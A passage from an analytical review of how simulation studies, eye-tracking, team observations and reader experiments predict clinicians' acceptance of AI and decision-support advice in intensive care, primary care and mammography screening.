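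The 29% could reflect under-reliance, with doctors blocking good advice, or ordinary disagreement, because intensive care doctors differ widely on fluid. Among the 19 doctors in the eye-tracking analysis, the first fluid dose was on average 217 ml/h away from the group's mean. Their final fluid doses were 171 ml/h away from the safe advice and 155 ml/h away from the unsafe advice, so the "safe" fluid doses were no closer to what doctors wanted. For noradrenaline, the distances were 0.04 from the safe advice and 0.30 from the unsafe advice, so doctors probably recognised most of the unsafe advice by its noradrenaline dose.

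Doctors who stopped a dose also didn't always ignore it. Doctors changed their own prescription in 105 of the 228 visits (46%). After safe advice, they changed fluid by an average of 80 ml/h and noradrenaline by 0.01. After unsafe advice, they changed fluid by 40 ml/h and noradrenaline by 0.08, which is nearly the whole safe dose for the woman of 84. The 0.08 average could reflect small changes by most doctors or large changes by a few, since one doctor in six accepting an extra 0.5 would be enough to produce it. The dose plots suggest that a few doctors made large changes. For the woman of 84, unsafe advice visibly shifted the group's noradrenaline doses, but not those of the doctors who didn't want a second opinion.

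### The nurse who argued back

In one of each doctor's two unsafe visits, the nurse then challenged the decision with three scripted arguments. If the doctor would stop the dose, the nurse said that the AI had seen thousands more patients, that new technology is pointless if nobody uses it, and that the family might object if the team had gone against the AI. If the doctor would let the dose run, the nurse asked whether the AI had ever seen a patient like this one, whether anyone understood how it worked, and how protected the team would be if they had followed a computer over their own judgement.

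Thirty-six of the 38 doctors kept to their decision when the nurse objected. The other two, both junior, had wanted to stop an unsafe dose but now accepted it. Festor et al. reasonably treat this as evidence that colleagues can sway a minority of doctors towards unsafe advice. Less attention has gone to the doctors who were already letting the unsafe dose run. At the study's average rate, there would have been six or seven of them, and none changed their minds.

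Both findings are uncertain because the study included so few doctors. Two out of 38 is 5%, but the true rate could be from below 1% to about 18%. The paper's interval for the share who held firm extends to 103%, because the usual approximation is inaccurate this close to 100%. In addition, the nurse was played by a researcher following a fixed script. A nurse who has worked with the doctor for years might have far more influence, in either direction.

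### Where the doctors looked

Each doctor wore glasses with cameras that tracked their eyes, connected to a laptop in a small backpack. The researchers counted fixations, the moments when the eye holds still on something, as a stand-in for attention. The eye-tracking worked for only 19 of the 38 doctors, because the others failed the calibration or lost the connection.

This loss seems to have biased the sample toward junior doctors, although Festor and colleagues report no evidence of bias. They class 21 of all the doctors (55%) as senior, but only six of the 19 with usable recordings. That is about 29% of the senior doctors, compared with 76% of the junior ones, so the gaze results are mostly about junior doctors.

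Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, analyse those 19. Doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations against 704, a rise of 37%. They did not look significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin. The researchers took this to mean that the doctors made no outward attempt to work out why the advice was wrong. They may be right, but a doctor who sees 0.75 recommended for a frail woman of 84 has little need to check the chart again to know that the advice is wrong.

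The screen showed four explanations at once, one in each corner, and the researchers rotated their positions between visits. The table gives the ratio of each explanation's share of the doctors' gaze to its share of their field of view, so 1 would mean they looked at it as much as chance predicts.

| Explanation | Gaze compared with chance |
|---|---|
| The three past cases that most influenced the model | 6.1 |
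| The predicted change in short-term risk of death after the new dose | 5.3 |
| A sentence on how much better the model rated this dose than the alternatives | 4.2 |
| The five measurements that counted most | 3.3 |

After the experiment, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations in general at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. They rated the past cases at 1.4, the only rating significantly below 3.2, although the past cases had drawn the most gaze for their size. Across all four explanations, Nagendran and colleagues found no correlation between how much doctors looked at an explanation and how useful they rated it.

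This mismatch is a good reason not to judge an explanation by a questionnaire, but it doesn't justify trusting gaze instead. The past cases were mostly text, which takes longer to read than a chart, so doctors may have looked at them longer because they were harder to read. Eye-tracking also doesn't record what doctors hear or touch. The mannequin scored only 1.3 and was the only object that doctors didn't look at significantly more than chance predicts, but they may well have been listening to its lungs while looking elsewhere.

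Doctors' fixations on the explanations averaged 75 when the dosing advice was safe and 94 when it was unsafe, but the study was too small to distinguish this rise of about 25% from chance. If the true difference is that large, the researchers would have needed roughly 57 doctors with usable recordings, or about 114 recruits at the same rate of loss. The data therefore show, at most, no clear extra attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe. The paper acknowledges this, though its abstract sounds a little firmer.

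A more basic problem is that each patient's explanations were identical whether the dose was safe or unsafe. The researchers had not written separate reasoning for the unsafe doses, so a careful reader had no flawed reasoning to find. The study therefore shows how doctors respond to explanations that carry no warning, but not whether a good explanation would help them spot an unsafe dose.

The team had also tested the same task earlier in an on-screen vignette experiment. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) report in the abstract of *Clinical Evaluation Framework Using Behavioural & Visual Attention Read-Outs for Explainable AI*, the preprint of the eye-tracking paper, that prescriptions varied differently in the two settings, with and without explanations. The abstract doesn't give the size or direction of the difference, and the published paper leaves the comparison out, which is unfortunate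 because very few teams have tested the same task at both levels of realism. The published dose shifts allow only a loose comparison. AI advice moved fluid doses by 90 ml/h in the vignettes, and safe AI advice moved them by 80 ml/h in the mock ward, but the vignette figure compares different doctors treating the same patient, while the mock-ward figure compares each doctor's doses before and after the advice.

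### Whole teams

The nurse in the Imperial study could only follow a script, whereas a nurse on a real ward may notice a wrong dose and may or may not mention it.

Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI teaming*, studied 180 intensive care doctors and nurses at a Swiss teaching hospital, in 45 teams of four. Each team had to diagnose and treat a mannequin simulating a heart attack, a collapsed lung or septic shock. The "AI agent" was a ventilator that adjusts its own settings to the patient's breathing, and all participants had worked with it for at least six months. It gave no diagnostic advice, but its data could support or contradict a diagnosis.

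An observer coded 9,850 actions and remarks from the videos, including looking something up on the ventilator, asking a colleague, proposing a new diagnosis and "speaking up" (voicing a doubt about what others were saying or doing). In the paper's example, someone rejects a colleague's diagnosis because the ventilator shows breaths that are far too small. Two specialists scored each team's treatment against a checklist, and the researchers split the teams into a better and a worse half.

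They then calculated how often one kind of action came directly after another. A *z*-value of 0 means the sequence occurred as often as chance predicts, and values above 1.96 or below −1.96 are statistically significant.

| Sequence | Better teams | Worse teams |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the ventilator, then speaks up | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Checks the ventilator, then proposes a new diagnosis | 3.01 | 1.55 |
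| Asks a colleague, then speaks up | −2.06 | −1.92 |
| Asks a colleague, then proposes a new diagnosis | −2.68 | −3.03 |

Better teams differed from worse teams in the order of events, with someone tending to voice a doubt right after a look at the ventilator. They did not consult the ventilator or speak up significantly more often overall. Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to contradict a colleague when the evidence comes from a machine, because they are less afraid of being blamed if it turns out to be wrong.

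A test with one user could not have found this, since the doctor would have had nobody to contradict. The finding also matters for the sepsis display, because a nurse who sees the recommended dose could use it either to question a doctor's mistake or to press the doctor to accept a bad recommendation, as the nurse in the Imperial simulation was instructed to do.

The gap between better and worse teams is convincing for speaking up, but for new diagnoses the difference between 3.01 and 1.55 could easily be due to chance. The negative values after asking a colleague may be a poor measure of courage, because the colleague usually answers, which leaves less room for someone to voice a doubt immediately after the question. The study was also observational, so it can't rule out that good teams speak up after reading the ventilator because they are good, in which case teaching weaker teams to read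 it more would not make them speak up more.

A small randomised trial in Finland points to the opposite effect on team discussion. In *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, Gustafsson, Lehtonen-Smeds and Pakkasjärvi (2026) put eight teams of final-year medical students through 18 trauma scenarios with mannequins and simpler models, and gave four of the teams ChatGPT on a laptop. Facilitators noticed that the teams with ChatGPT talked less, as students turned to the laptop or silently read its answers, and that they often deferred to it without discussing the case. The facilitators scored teamwork from 1 to 5, giving all four teams without ChatGPT a 5 and the teams with it 3, 3, 4 and 5.

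Accuracy didn't improve either. Across the scenarios, the teams without ChatGPT answered 67 of 72 questions correctly and the teams with it answered 60 of 72. None of the teams with ChatGPT knew when to open the chest after inserting a drain, while all four of the other teams did.

None of these differences in teamwork or accuracy was statistically significant, and with four teams on each side, almost no difference could have been. The facilitators knew which teams had the laptop when they scored them. The students also typed in Finnish, which Gustafsson and colleagues think made the chatbot's answers worse. Even so, the contrast with the Swiss teams is plausible. The experienced staff used a familiar machine's output as evidence when they argued about a case, while the students, who had no training in using the chatbot, seem to have relied on it instead of arguing the case among themselves.

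This kind of testing is less developed in anaesthesia. *The Cognitive Transaction* (2026), a research agenda for AI in the operating theatre, calls for realistic simulations with eye-tracking in which patient data change during the case. It recommends studying how anaesthetists work a prediction into their thinking, as well as whether they accept it. According to the paper, recent work in critical care found that visual attention did not reliably increase when the advice was unsafe. If this refers to the Imperial study, it is true of the explanations, chart, monitor and mannequin, but attention to the AI screen as a whole clearly rose.

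### How the staging shaped the 83%

A doctor can stop every unsafe dose by stopping everything, so the 83% only means something next to the 29%. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates people's ability to tell two things apart from their general readiness to object. It combines the two rates into one measure of ability:

*d′* = *z*(83%) − *z*(29%) = 0.95 − (−0.55) ≈ 1.5

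Here *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. Guessing gives a *d′* of 0. The doctors scored 1.5, which is clearly better than guessing but some way from reliable, even though the doses were extreme.

The staging could have changed the stop rate by making doctors more suspicious or by making the errors easier to see. Telling them that nobody had evaluated the tool prospectively probably made them more suspicious, and a hospital that switches on an approved product is unlikely to introduce it that way. If a more reassuring briefing had led doctors to stop only 10% of the safe doses, without changing their ability to tell safe doses from unsafe ones, the same formula predicts that they would have stopped about 59% of the unsafe ones. That figure is rough because the theory simplifies how people judge, but it shows how much a sentence in a briefing could affect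 the stop rate.

The safe first case was meant to build some trust, which should have lowered the stop rate. But one case can build only a little trust, and doctors may soon have grown wary because two of the next five recommendations were dangerous. The fourth question also reminded doctors at every bed that the AI's dose might need stopping, a reminder they would not get from a display on a real ward.

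The extreme doses made errors easier to see, and Festor and colleagues write that their definition of unsafe could lead them to overestimate how often doctors would stop unsafe advice. Doctors would presumably stop fewer recommendations if the AI suggested 0.15 where 0.09 was right, though specialists might not agree that 0.15 is wrong.

The calm room probably helped too, since doctors had no deadline and took 5.4 minutes per patient on average. The scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) lists time pressure as one factor that can make clinicians more likely to accept wrong suggestions.

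Because the researchers made up the advice, they could show each patient with both safe and unsafe doses, which a real model would not have produced on request. But as in the on-screen experiments, they could also pair glaring errors with patients whom a real model would get right, which probably raised the stop rate.

Some design choices may have made the doctors look worse. Intensive care doctors seldom prescribe an hourly dose of noradrenaline. They normally set a blood pressure target, and the nurse adjusts the drug to reach it. The unfamiliar task may have made wrong doses harder to spot, and on a ward the nurse might correct a bad dose within minutes.

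The study asked for only one decision per patient, which could have overstated or understated the risk from bad recommendations. On a real ward, a doctor who accepts a recommendation for too much fluid at ten o'clock can see the patient getting worse at eleven and change course, but the study did not allow later corrections. A real display would also offer a new dose every hour, and after twenty sensible ones the doctor might stop reading closely.

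The 83% seems more likely to overestimate than underestimate how often doctors would stop a bad dose from a working tool. It is more useful for setting a minimum on how often unsafe doses would get through, since about one in six did even when the errors were gross, the room was quiet and the doctors had reason to be wary.

### What a better test would cost

The most useful change would be to vary how bad the advice is. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports a team's argument that evaluations should test how people respond to good, mediocre and poor AI performance. For the sepsis display, researchers could add moderately wrong doses, have a panel of specialists rate how harmful each would be, and see where the stop rate starts to fall.

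A comparison group without AI would also help. In the Imperial study, every doctor prescribed first without the advice and then with it, so some of the changes may come from being asked twice. The University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (2026) describes plans to simulate the decision to take a patient off a ventilator, with and without AI support.

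Some doctors should also see the advice as soon as they walk in, because doctors tend to defer more to advice they see before forming their own judgement. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an on-screen experiment about medical emergencies, participants often made their first decisions while the information was still arriving.

Mannequins can simulate a patient's response to treatment. *Improving emergency management of status epilepticus* (2026), a randomised trial about prolonged seizures that did not involve AI, used a mannequin whose vital signs changed with the treatment given. Software can play the patient when the work is mostly conversation, but this would not work for a sedated patient on a ventilator. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* used a language model that spoke as the patient, answered only what the doctor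 asked and refused requests for advanced tests.

All of this costs doctors' time. To detect a difference between two stop rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ with the usual 80% chance of success, each version of the test needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

unsafe visits. If doctors stop 83% of unsafe doses in a calm room and 70% in a rushed one, that comes to about 163 visits for each room. With two unsafe patients per doctor, the comparison takes 163 doctors, more than four times as many as the Imperial team recruited, and each of them for about an hour.

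Testing explanations properly takes even more doctors. Nagendran and colleagues say that a better design would cross safe and unsafe advice with good, poor and absent explanations, which makes six conditions. Three of them involve unsafe advice, so detecting differences of the same size would take about 490 unsafe visits, or 245 doctors. Testing several decisions per patient also multiplies the scenarios. Three decisions an hour apart, each with safe or unsafe advice, give 2³ = 8 versions of every patient, without accounting for what the doctor did in between. Festor and colleagues kept to one decision per patient for this reason.

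Attaching a study to existing training may be a cheaper way to recruit participants. In the Swiss study, Bienefeld and colleagues recruited 180 clinicians through simulation training that the hospital already ran every year, during working hours and without paying anyone extra. The Imperial team paid doctors to come in separately. A hospital could put one moderately wrong AI recommendation into each year's training and build up a large sample over time, though clinicians would probably learn from colleagues that the training includes a deliberate error.

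A team that can include only 40 doctors should probably leave out eye-tracking, which lost half of the Imperial sample and could not settle the question about explanations. It could first run a cheap on-screen experiment to find out which wrong doses doctors tend to accept, then test only those doses in the mock ward, with a second patient deteriorating in the next bed.

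## Tools and clinicians measured both in tests and in practice

Predictive validity is how well a test result forecasts what happens in practice. Measuring it requires results for the same tool or the same clinicians in both settings, which very few studies have. Richardson and colleagues write that developers almost never test decision support in real clinical sessions. Most of the evidence comes from one rule-based, non-AI antibiotic tool and from radiologists reading mammograms. None of these studies compared how often clinicians accept wrong AI advice in a test with how often they do so on a working ward, so applying the results to an AI display takes some guesswork.

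A test can also be accurate in some respects but not others. It may reveal the faults that clinicians later run into on a screen but badly overestimate how often they will open that screen. Or it may underestimate every radiologist's accuracy and still rank the radiologists correctly.

### An antibiotic tool followed through every stage

The strep and pneumonia tool from the near-live tests has an unusually long record. When a patient comes in with a sore throat or a cough, the electronic health record shows the clinician a short list of findings to tick. For an adult with a sore throat, these are fever, pus on the tonsils, tender glands in the neck and the absence of a cough. The tool uses the ticked findings to rate the risk of bacterial infection as low, intermediate or high. It then offers an order set for that risk level, which is a ready-made bundle of tests, prescriptions, notes and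 patient instructions.

It is meant to cut unnecessary antibiotics. *Reducing prescribing of antibiotics for acute respiratory infections* (Stevens, Agbakoba and colleagues, 2023) cites figures showing that strep causes about 10% of adult sore throats, but 61% of patients with a sore throat get antibiotics.

The tool did well in its first randomised trial, which the team ran at a single academic centre and published in 2013. Stevens and colleagues put the cut in antibiotic prescribing at 35%. The trial's counts, which *Reduction of antibiotic prescriptions for acute respiratory tract infections in primary care* lists, give a smaller figure. Clinicians with the tool prescribed antibiotics to 171 of 586 patients (29.2%), and clinicians without it to 153 of 398 (38.4%). That is a drop of about a quarter, or 26% after adjusting for age. The 35% is close to the drop in the odds:

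(171/415) / (153/245) ≈ 0.66

When prescriptions are this common, the percentage drop in odds is larger than the percentage drop in prescriptions. Still, a one-quarter reduction is large, and 58% adoption was high for a tool of this kind.

The team then adapted the tool for 33 clinics in Wisconsin and Utah and ran a larger randomised trial there. To prepare, the team interviewed clinicians, medical assistants and managers, then ran think-aloud sessions and near-live tests on the new version. During the trial, Richardson and colleagues watched three clinicians use the tool in six real visits.

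| Stage | Who took part | What came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Staff at both institutions | Ways of working differed between institutions, between clinics and even between clinicians in one clinic |
| Think-aloud sessions | Ten clinicians | Mostly how easy the tool was to use |
| Near-live tests | Eight clinicians | Ease of use, and more about whether the tool was useful |
| Live observation | Three clinicians | Interruptions in every visit, unused order sets, and patients whom the rules did not clearly fit |
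| Randomised trial | 541 clinicians | Clinicians completed the risk calculator in 6.9% of eligible visits |

The live visits exposed problems that a written case would be unlikely to produce. One patient wondered when they had last had a pneumonia vaccination, and the clinician left the tool to look it up. After each such detour, the clinician had to remember to return to the tool and know how to. In three of the six visits, the patient's story raised doubts about whether the rule applied. Two patients seemed to have sinusitis, and one had already been treated for the cough. In another visit, the clinician already knew that a strep test was positive but couldn't move on until the laboratory had registered the result, and had to step away from the patient to sort it out.

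Clinicians also seem to have misjudged when they would want the tool. In usability tests they strongly asked for it to appear earlier in the visit, so the team made it appear as soon as someone entered the reason for the visit. In live visits, they all left the alert immediately and went to their notes, because they couldn't answer the calculator's questions before talking to the patient. One called this "clunky".

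In live visits, clinicians liked filling in the calculator with the patient and showing them the result, mostly to explain an antibiotic decision and less to learn the risk themselves.

The trial found no significant effect. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics in 35% of visits at clinics with the tool and 36% at clinics without it (age-adjusted relative risk 0.99, 95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.11). The two groups ordered strep tests and chest X-rays about equally often. Clinicians with the tool signed the order set in only 0.9% of the visits that triggered the tool, and their use of the calculator fell steadily over the following months.

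The live observation had been broadly right about the order sets, which none of the three clinicians used. This is a decent result for six visits, but the visits took place in January 2017, more than a year after the first clinics received the tool and too late for the findings to shape the launch.

Other researchers are more positive about testing away from the clinic. In *Usability, Acceptability, and Safety Analysis of a Computer-Tailored Web-Based Exercise Intervention (ExerciseGuide)*, Evans, Forbes and colleagues (2021) used a laboratory to test a website for men with prostate cancer. They justify this choice by citing research in which laboratory and field tests gave similar results. Morgan and colleagues cite work showing that think-aloud and near-live sessions both uncover most kinds of usability problem, although near-live sessions reveal more about usefulness in real practice.

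These findings are compatible with the failure in Wisconsin and Utah. A laboratory test can show that a button is hard to find, and clinicians will probably have the same trouble in practice. But the early tests of the antibiotic tool couldn't show how often clinicians would use it. In the think-aloud sessions, an interviewer with a script told clinicians what to do next. In the near-live tests, clinicians had come in specifically to use the tool. Even for the live visits, Richardson and colleagues chose frequent users to make sure that someone would use it that day.

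### Why the same tool failed at other clinics

Low use is enough to explain the missing effect. Suppose that the whole benefit in the 2013 trial came from the 58% of cases in which clinicians used the tool. The overall drop was 9.2 percentage points, so each use would have lowered the chance of a prescription by about 9.2 / 0.58 ≈ 16 points. At 6.9% use, the expected drop is

16 × 0.069 ≈ 1.1 points,

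and the Wisconsin and Utah trial found a drop of about one point. Even if clinicians had prescribed no antibiotics at all in the visits where they completed the calculator, the overall rate would have fallen by only about 2.5 points (6.9% of 36%). So the tool may have worked as well as ever for the few clinicians who used it. This calculation assumes that those few resemble the users in 2013, which they may not.

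It is harder to say why use collapsed, but poor usability testing is unlikely to be the whole reason. The team had also examined usability the first time, as Mann, Kannry and colleagues (2011) had planned in *Rationale, design, and implementation protocol of an electronic health record*, so similar preparation came before both a success and a failure.

Around 2009, when the original study took place, only a handful of alerts interrupted a primary care doctor on a normal day, apart from warnings about drug interactions. By the time of the later trial, large electronic record systems often had hundreds of alerts aimed at primary care. Richardson and colleagues cite a count of 77 notifications per doctor per day. A usability session shows the clinician one alert, so it can't test how clinicians respond to that alert among 76 others.

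The adaptations may have backfired as well, even though they followed what clinicians had told the designers. *Design and implementation of electronic health record integrated clinical prediction rules (iCPR)* explains that the designers expected the tool to appear for some patients it couldn't help, such as people with asthma and a cough, so they let clinicians pass over the main alert without clicking. Some clinicians also had medical assistants prepare their documentation, so the usual triggers never reached them, and the team moved the tool to a less disruptive place. The team later suspected that it had blended into the background there.

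Clinicians may also have felt that they didn't need help with a sore throat. Short visits, overconfidence in their own diagnoses and patients who expect antibiotics all discourage clinicians from using such a tool. The team noticed the low use early, looked for barriers again and made several adjustments, but none solved the problem. Other antibiotic tools have also had low use, including one that clinicians used in only 7% of eligible visits.

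The 2013 trial was also fairly small, and its interval for the age-adjusted relative risk ran from 0.60 to 0.92. A true reduction of about 10% would fit both trials. In the later trial, clinicians in both groups attended a teaching session on the same rules, which may have improved prescribing in the comparison clinics and hidden some of the benefit.

Of these explanations, the many competing alerts and the tool's low visibility seem the most convincing because they directly account for the low use. A test could have caught either problem if clinicians had been free to ignore the tool during an ordinary day's work.

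The team's next version was for nurses, who would see patients with mild symptoms themselves. This time, simulation had some predictive value. In *Nursing Performance Using Clinical Prediction Rules for Acute Respiratory Infection Management*, 40 nurses and five physicians used clinical prediction rules on three sore throat cases and three cough cases. Nurses were right on 100% of the low-risk sore throat cases and physicians on 80%, though with only five physicians, one person may account for the gap. Accuracy varied widely on the cough cases.

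In *Barriers and Enablers for Sustaining Nurse-Led Use of Clinical Decision Support Tools*, Tiase, Tovar and colleagues interviewed 22 nurses and nurse leaders after a trial of the nurse-led version and found a similar split. Nurses liked the sore throat tool, and one said her clinic would use it constantly. Many were uneasy about coughs because they feared missing something when listening to a patient's lungs. The simulation predicted which task would give nurses trouble better than the earlier usability tests predicted use, perhaps because skill carries over from a written case to practice more easily than the decision to open a tool.

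### Radiologists in the laboratory and in the clinic

Mammography allows a more exact comparison because a radiologist can read the same image once in routine practice and again in an experiment. The next two studies measured how well radiologists read in each setting, but did not test AI advice.

In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) had nine experienced radiologists rate mammograms in a laboratory, using the same scale they used at work. Some were mammograms they had already read in the clinic, and the rest were a common set that none of them had read there. Both sets contained more abnormal cases than normal screening does. On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic than in the laboratory (p = 0.035), and they differed less from one another in the clinic.

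Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found the opposite for missed cancers. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, half of them showing a cancer, to a hospital's normal screening workload under invented names. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. Fourteen radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case as unusual while reading it. Nine months after the last insertion, six of them read all 100 in one session of about three hours, knowing that it was a study.

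| | In the clinic, about 1% with cancer | In the laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women wrongly flagged | 20% | 27% |

The difference in missed cancers was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader, so the cancers were visible. Evans and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the prevalence effect.

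Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, describes a laboratory experiment with a very similar pattern. People searching images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. This is probably because people stop searching sooner when targets are rare, and also want more evidence before they report one.

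A radiologist who wants more evidence before reporting cancer will miss more cancers but raise fewer false alarms, and need not be any worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue. This partly reconciles the two studies, since Gur and colleagues judged overall performance and Evans and colleagues were mainly interested in misses. In an earlier laboratory study by Gur's team, 14 radiologists read chest images at five levels of prevalence, and their overall ability to separate abnormal from normal images did not change.

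But greater caution can't explain all of the gap. The *d′* formula from the mock ward gives about 1.4 for the clinic readings and 1.8 for the laboratory readings, so the radiologists were also worse at telling cancers from healthy breasts in the clinic. If they had only become more cautious, false alarms would have fallen from 27% to about 10%, but they fell only to 20%.

The choice of cases probably explains some of the rest. Some of the cancers that Evans and colleagues used came from mammograms that a radiologist had originally read as normal, with the cancer visible only in hindsight. Such cases are easy to miss in a normal day's work. Gur and colleagues used mammograms that their own radiologists had already read in the clinic. Many cancers are in clinic records because someone spotted them, so a set drawn from those records could favour the clinic reading. Gur's radiologists also had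 real patients to worry about in the clinic, but not in the laboratory.

The two settings in the Evans study differed in more than prevalence. The laboratory readers knew they were in an experiment, and there were six of them compared with 14 in the clinic, although the pattern held when the researchers compared only those six. Researchers cannot vary prevalence alone, because raising the share of cancers to 50% in a real clinic would immediately reveal the study, and a laboratory version at 1% would require radiologists to read thousands of normal mammograms.

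Each result is credible, and together they show that a company can't estimate the clinic figure by subtracting a fixed amount from the laboratory figure. Even the direction of the difference depends on the cases, the readers and whether the company counts misses or overall accuracy.

### Whether the best test-takers are the best at work

A test that misestimates radiologists' accuracy could still identify the strongest and weakest of them. In *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*, Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017) checked this with 83 US radiologists. They compared each radiologist's results on a test set of about 110 mammograms with their record in real screening.

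The correlation between the radiologists' results in the test and in practice was 0.15 for sensitivity (the share of cancers caught) and 0.14 for specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared). Neither figure differed significantly from zero. A correlation of 1 would mean that the test ranked the radiologists perfectly. Earlier studies with 20 to 39 readers had found correlations from below zero to 0.57, but disagreed on whether sensitivity or specificity carried over from the test to practice.

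Some of this weakness is noise, because the records contained an average of only 26 cancers per radiologist. A radiologist who truly catches 87% of cancers could easily score anywhere from about 74% to 100% on 26 of them. Noise is a poor explanation for the weak result on specificity, which the test barely predicted even with an average of over 3,500 healthy women per radiologist.

The correlation for sensitivity depended on the mix of cases in the test. In sets with 15 cancers, many of them hard to see, it rose to 0.46, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.69. With 30 cancers it was close to zero. Hard cases presumably separate good radiologists from average ones better than obvious cases do. Miglioretti and colleagues are less sure why fewer cancers should help, but such a set is closer to real screening.

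The researchers also compared readings of the same mammograms in the tests and in practice, mostly by different radiologists. Sensitivity was similar, at 72% to 83% in the tests and 73% to 83% in practice. Radiologists correctly cleared 62% to 69% of the healthy women in the tests, compared with 47% to 62% in the clinics. Miglioretti and colleagues also cite a study in which ten radiologists read 200 mammograms in both settings and agreed well with their own clinic readings, as long as they could see the patient's earlier images. Removing information that clinicians normally use may therefore distort a test more than running it outside the clinic.

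### Software that marks mammograms

Older computer-aided detection software, which marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, shows that results from enriched test sets can mislead. Kunar notes that developers typically tested it on sets with many cancers. In real screening it brought little benefit, despite estimated costs of over $400 million a year. In a large US comparison published by Constance Lehman and colleagues in 2015, radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it.

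When cancer is rare, a larger share of the software's marks are false. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened in North America. If the software wrongly marks a quarter of healthy mammograms, as it did by design in one of Kunar's experiments, 1,000 screenings produce about 249 false marks and at most four true ones. Radiologists will soon learn to dismiss most marks. But people who have come to depend on the software miss more of the cancers it fails to mark. Kunar cites experiments in which wrong marks did more harm when targets were rare.

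Kunar also tested when the marks should appear, using volunteers with no training in mammography. Volunteers had fewer misses when the marks appeared only after they had searched the image themselves than when the marks were there from the start, with no increase in false alarms. When they could choose whether to see the marks, they chose to in only 34% of trials. This may help explain why busy clinicians skipped an optional antibiotic calculator.

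Modern AI software has done better in practice than the older tools, and better than one reader study might have suggested. In that 2019 study, Alejandro Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues had 14 radiologists read 240 mammograms, 100 of them from women with cancer, with and without the AI system Transpara. The radiologists caught 86% of the cancers with the AI and 83% without it.

The Swedish MASAI trial later randomised about 106,000 women to screening with or without a newer version of the same system. The AI assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas on the riskier mammograms. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading by two radiologists, and cut the number of readings by 44%. In the final results, published in 2026, cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women)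 than without it (1.76). Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it.

The reader study therefore predicted the right direction of change and, if anything, underestimated the gain. The two results are only roughly comparable, because the software had improved by the time of the trial, and the trial changed who read which mammogram as well as what they saw. MASAI also didn't measure how often radiologists accepted a wrong mark or dismissed a right one. A hospital can conclude that this way of screening works, but not that its radiologists handle the AI's errors as the readers in an experiment did.

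### The mock ward's stop rates when errors are rare

No one has tested a sepsis display this way, so the calculation here is an illustration. In the Imperial mock ward, where the researchers had made a third of the recommendations unsafe, doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones. Suppose a tool in clinical use gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are unsafe. At the same rates, doctors would stop about 17 unsafe doses (0.83 × 20) and about 284 safe ones (0.29 × 980).

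| Situation, per 1,000 recommendations | Unsafe doses stopped | Safe doses stopped | Overall stop rate | Share of stops that hit safe advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mock ward's mix of advice | 276 of 333 | 193 of 667 | 47% | 41% |
| 20 unsafe, same stop rates | 17 of 20 | 284 of 980 | 30% | 94% |
| 20 unsafe, doctors readier to accept | 12 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 11% | 89% |
| 20 unsafe, doctors check only half of the doses | 8 of 20 | 142 of 980 | 15% | 94% |

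The overall stop rate falls from 47% to 30%, although the doctors behave the same way. About 95% of the recommendations they stop are now safe, compared with 40% in the mock ward. A manager who reviewed those stops would probably conclude that the doctors were being stubborn and urge them to trust the tool more.

Doctors probably wouldn't behave exactly as before, however. The third row of the table uses the earlier estimate that doctors who stop only 10% of safe doses would stop about 59% of unsafe ones, so eight of the 20 unsafe doses would get through instead of three. Similarly, missed cancers in the Evans study rose by a factor of 2.5 between the laboratory and the clinic. If the 17% of unsafe doses that doctors let through rose by the same factor, eight or nine would reach the patient.

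In the last row, doctors accept half of all recommendations without reading them and treat the rest as they did in the mock ward. They let twelve unsafe doses through, the worst result in the table. Yet their overall stop rate is 15%, compared with 11% for the doctors who read everything and let only eight through. A hospital that tracked only its override rate would wrongly judge the doctors who skip half the recommendations to be more careful.

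Adding known errors to a task may keep people alert, but it can also increase false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, researchers inserted fake targets into a simulated breast screening task. People found more of the real targets, but their false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, which the researchers considered too high for real screening. Evans and colleagues suggest that clinics could use inserted mammograms to check radiologists' performance. This is practical when radiologists read images hours or days after the patient has gone home. Intensive care units can't easily insert fake cases because staff see their patients in person.

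### Other differences between a test and a ward

Time pressure is the most plausible of the remaining differences, but there is little direct evidence of its effect on reliance. Most live visits with the antibiotic tool lasted about 15 minutes, and clinicians spent about one minute on the tool. They spent at most 3% of the visit listening to the patient without also working on the computer. In a think-aloud session, a clinician had up to 45 minutes for a single case. This difference helps explain why people skip a tool, but it does not show whether they accept wrong advice from one. In the earlier experiment on counting tumour cells, a deadline did not make people more likely to be misled by wrong AI advice, although their errors became larger.

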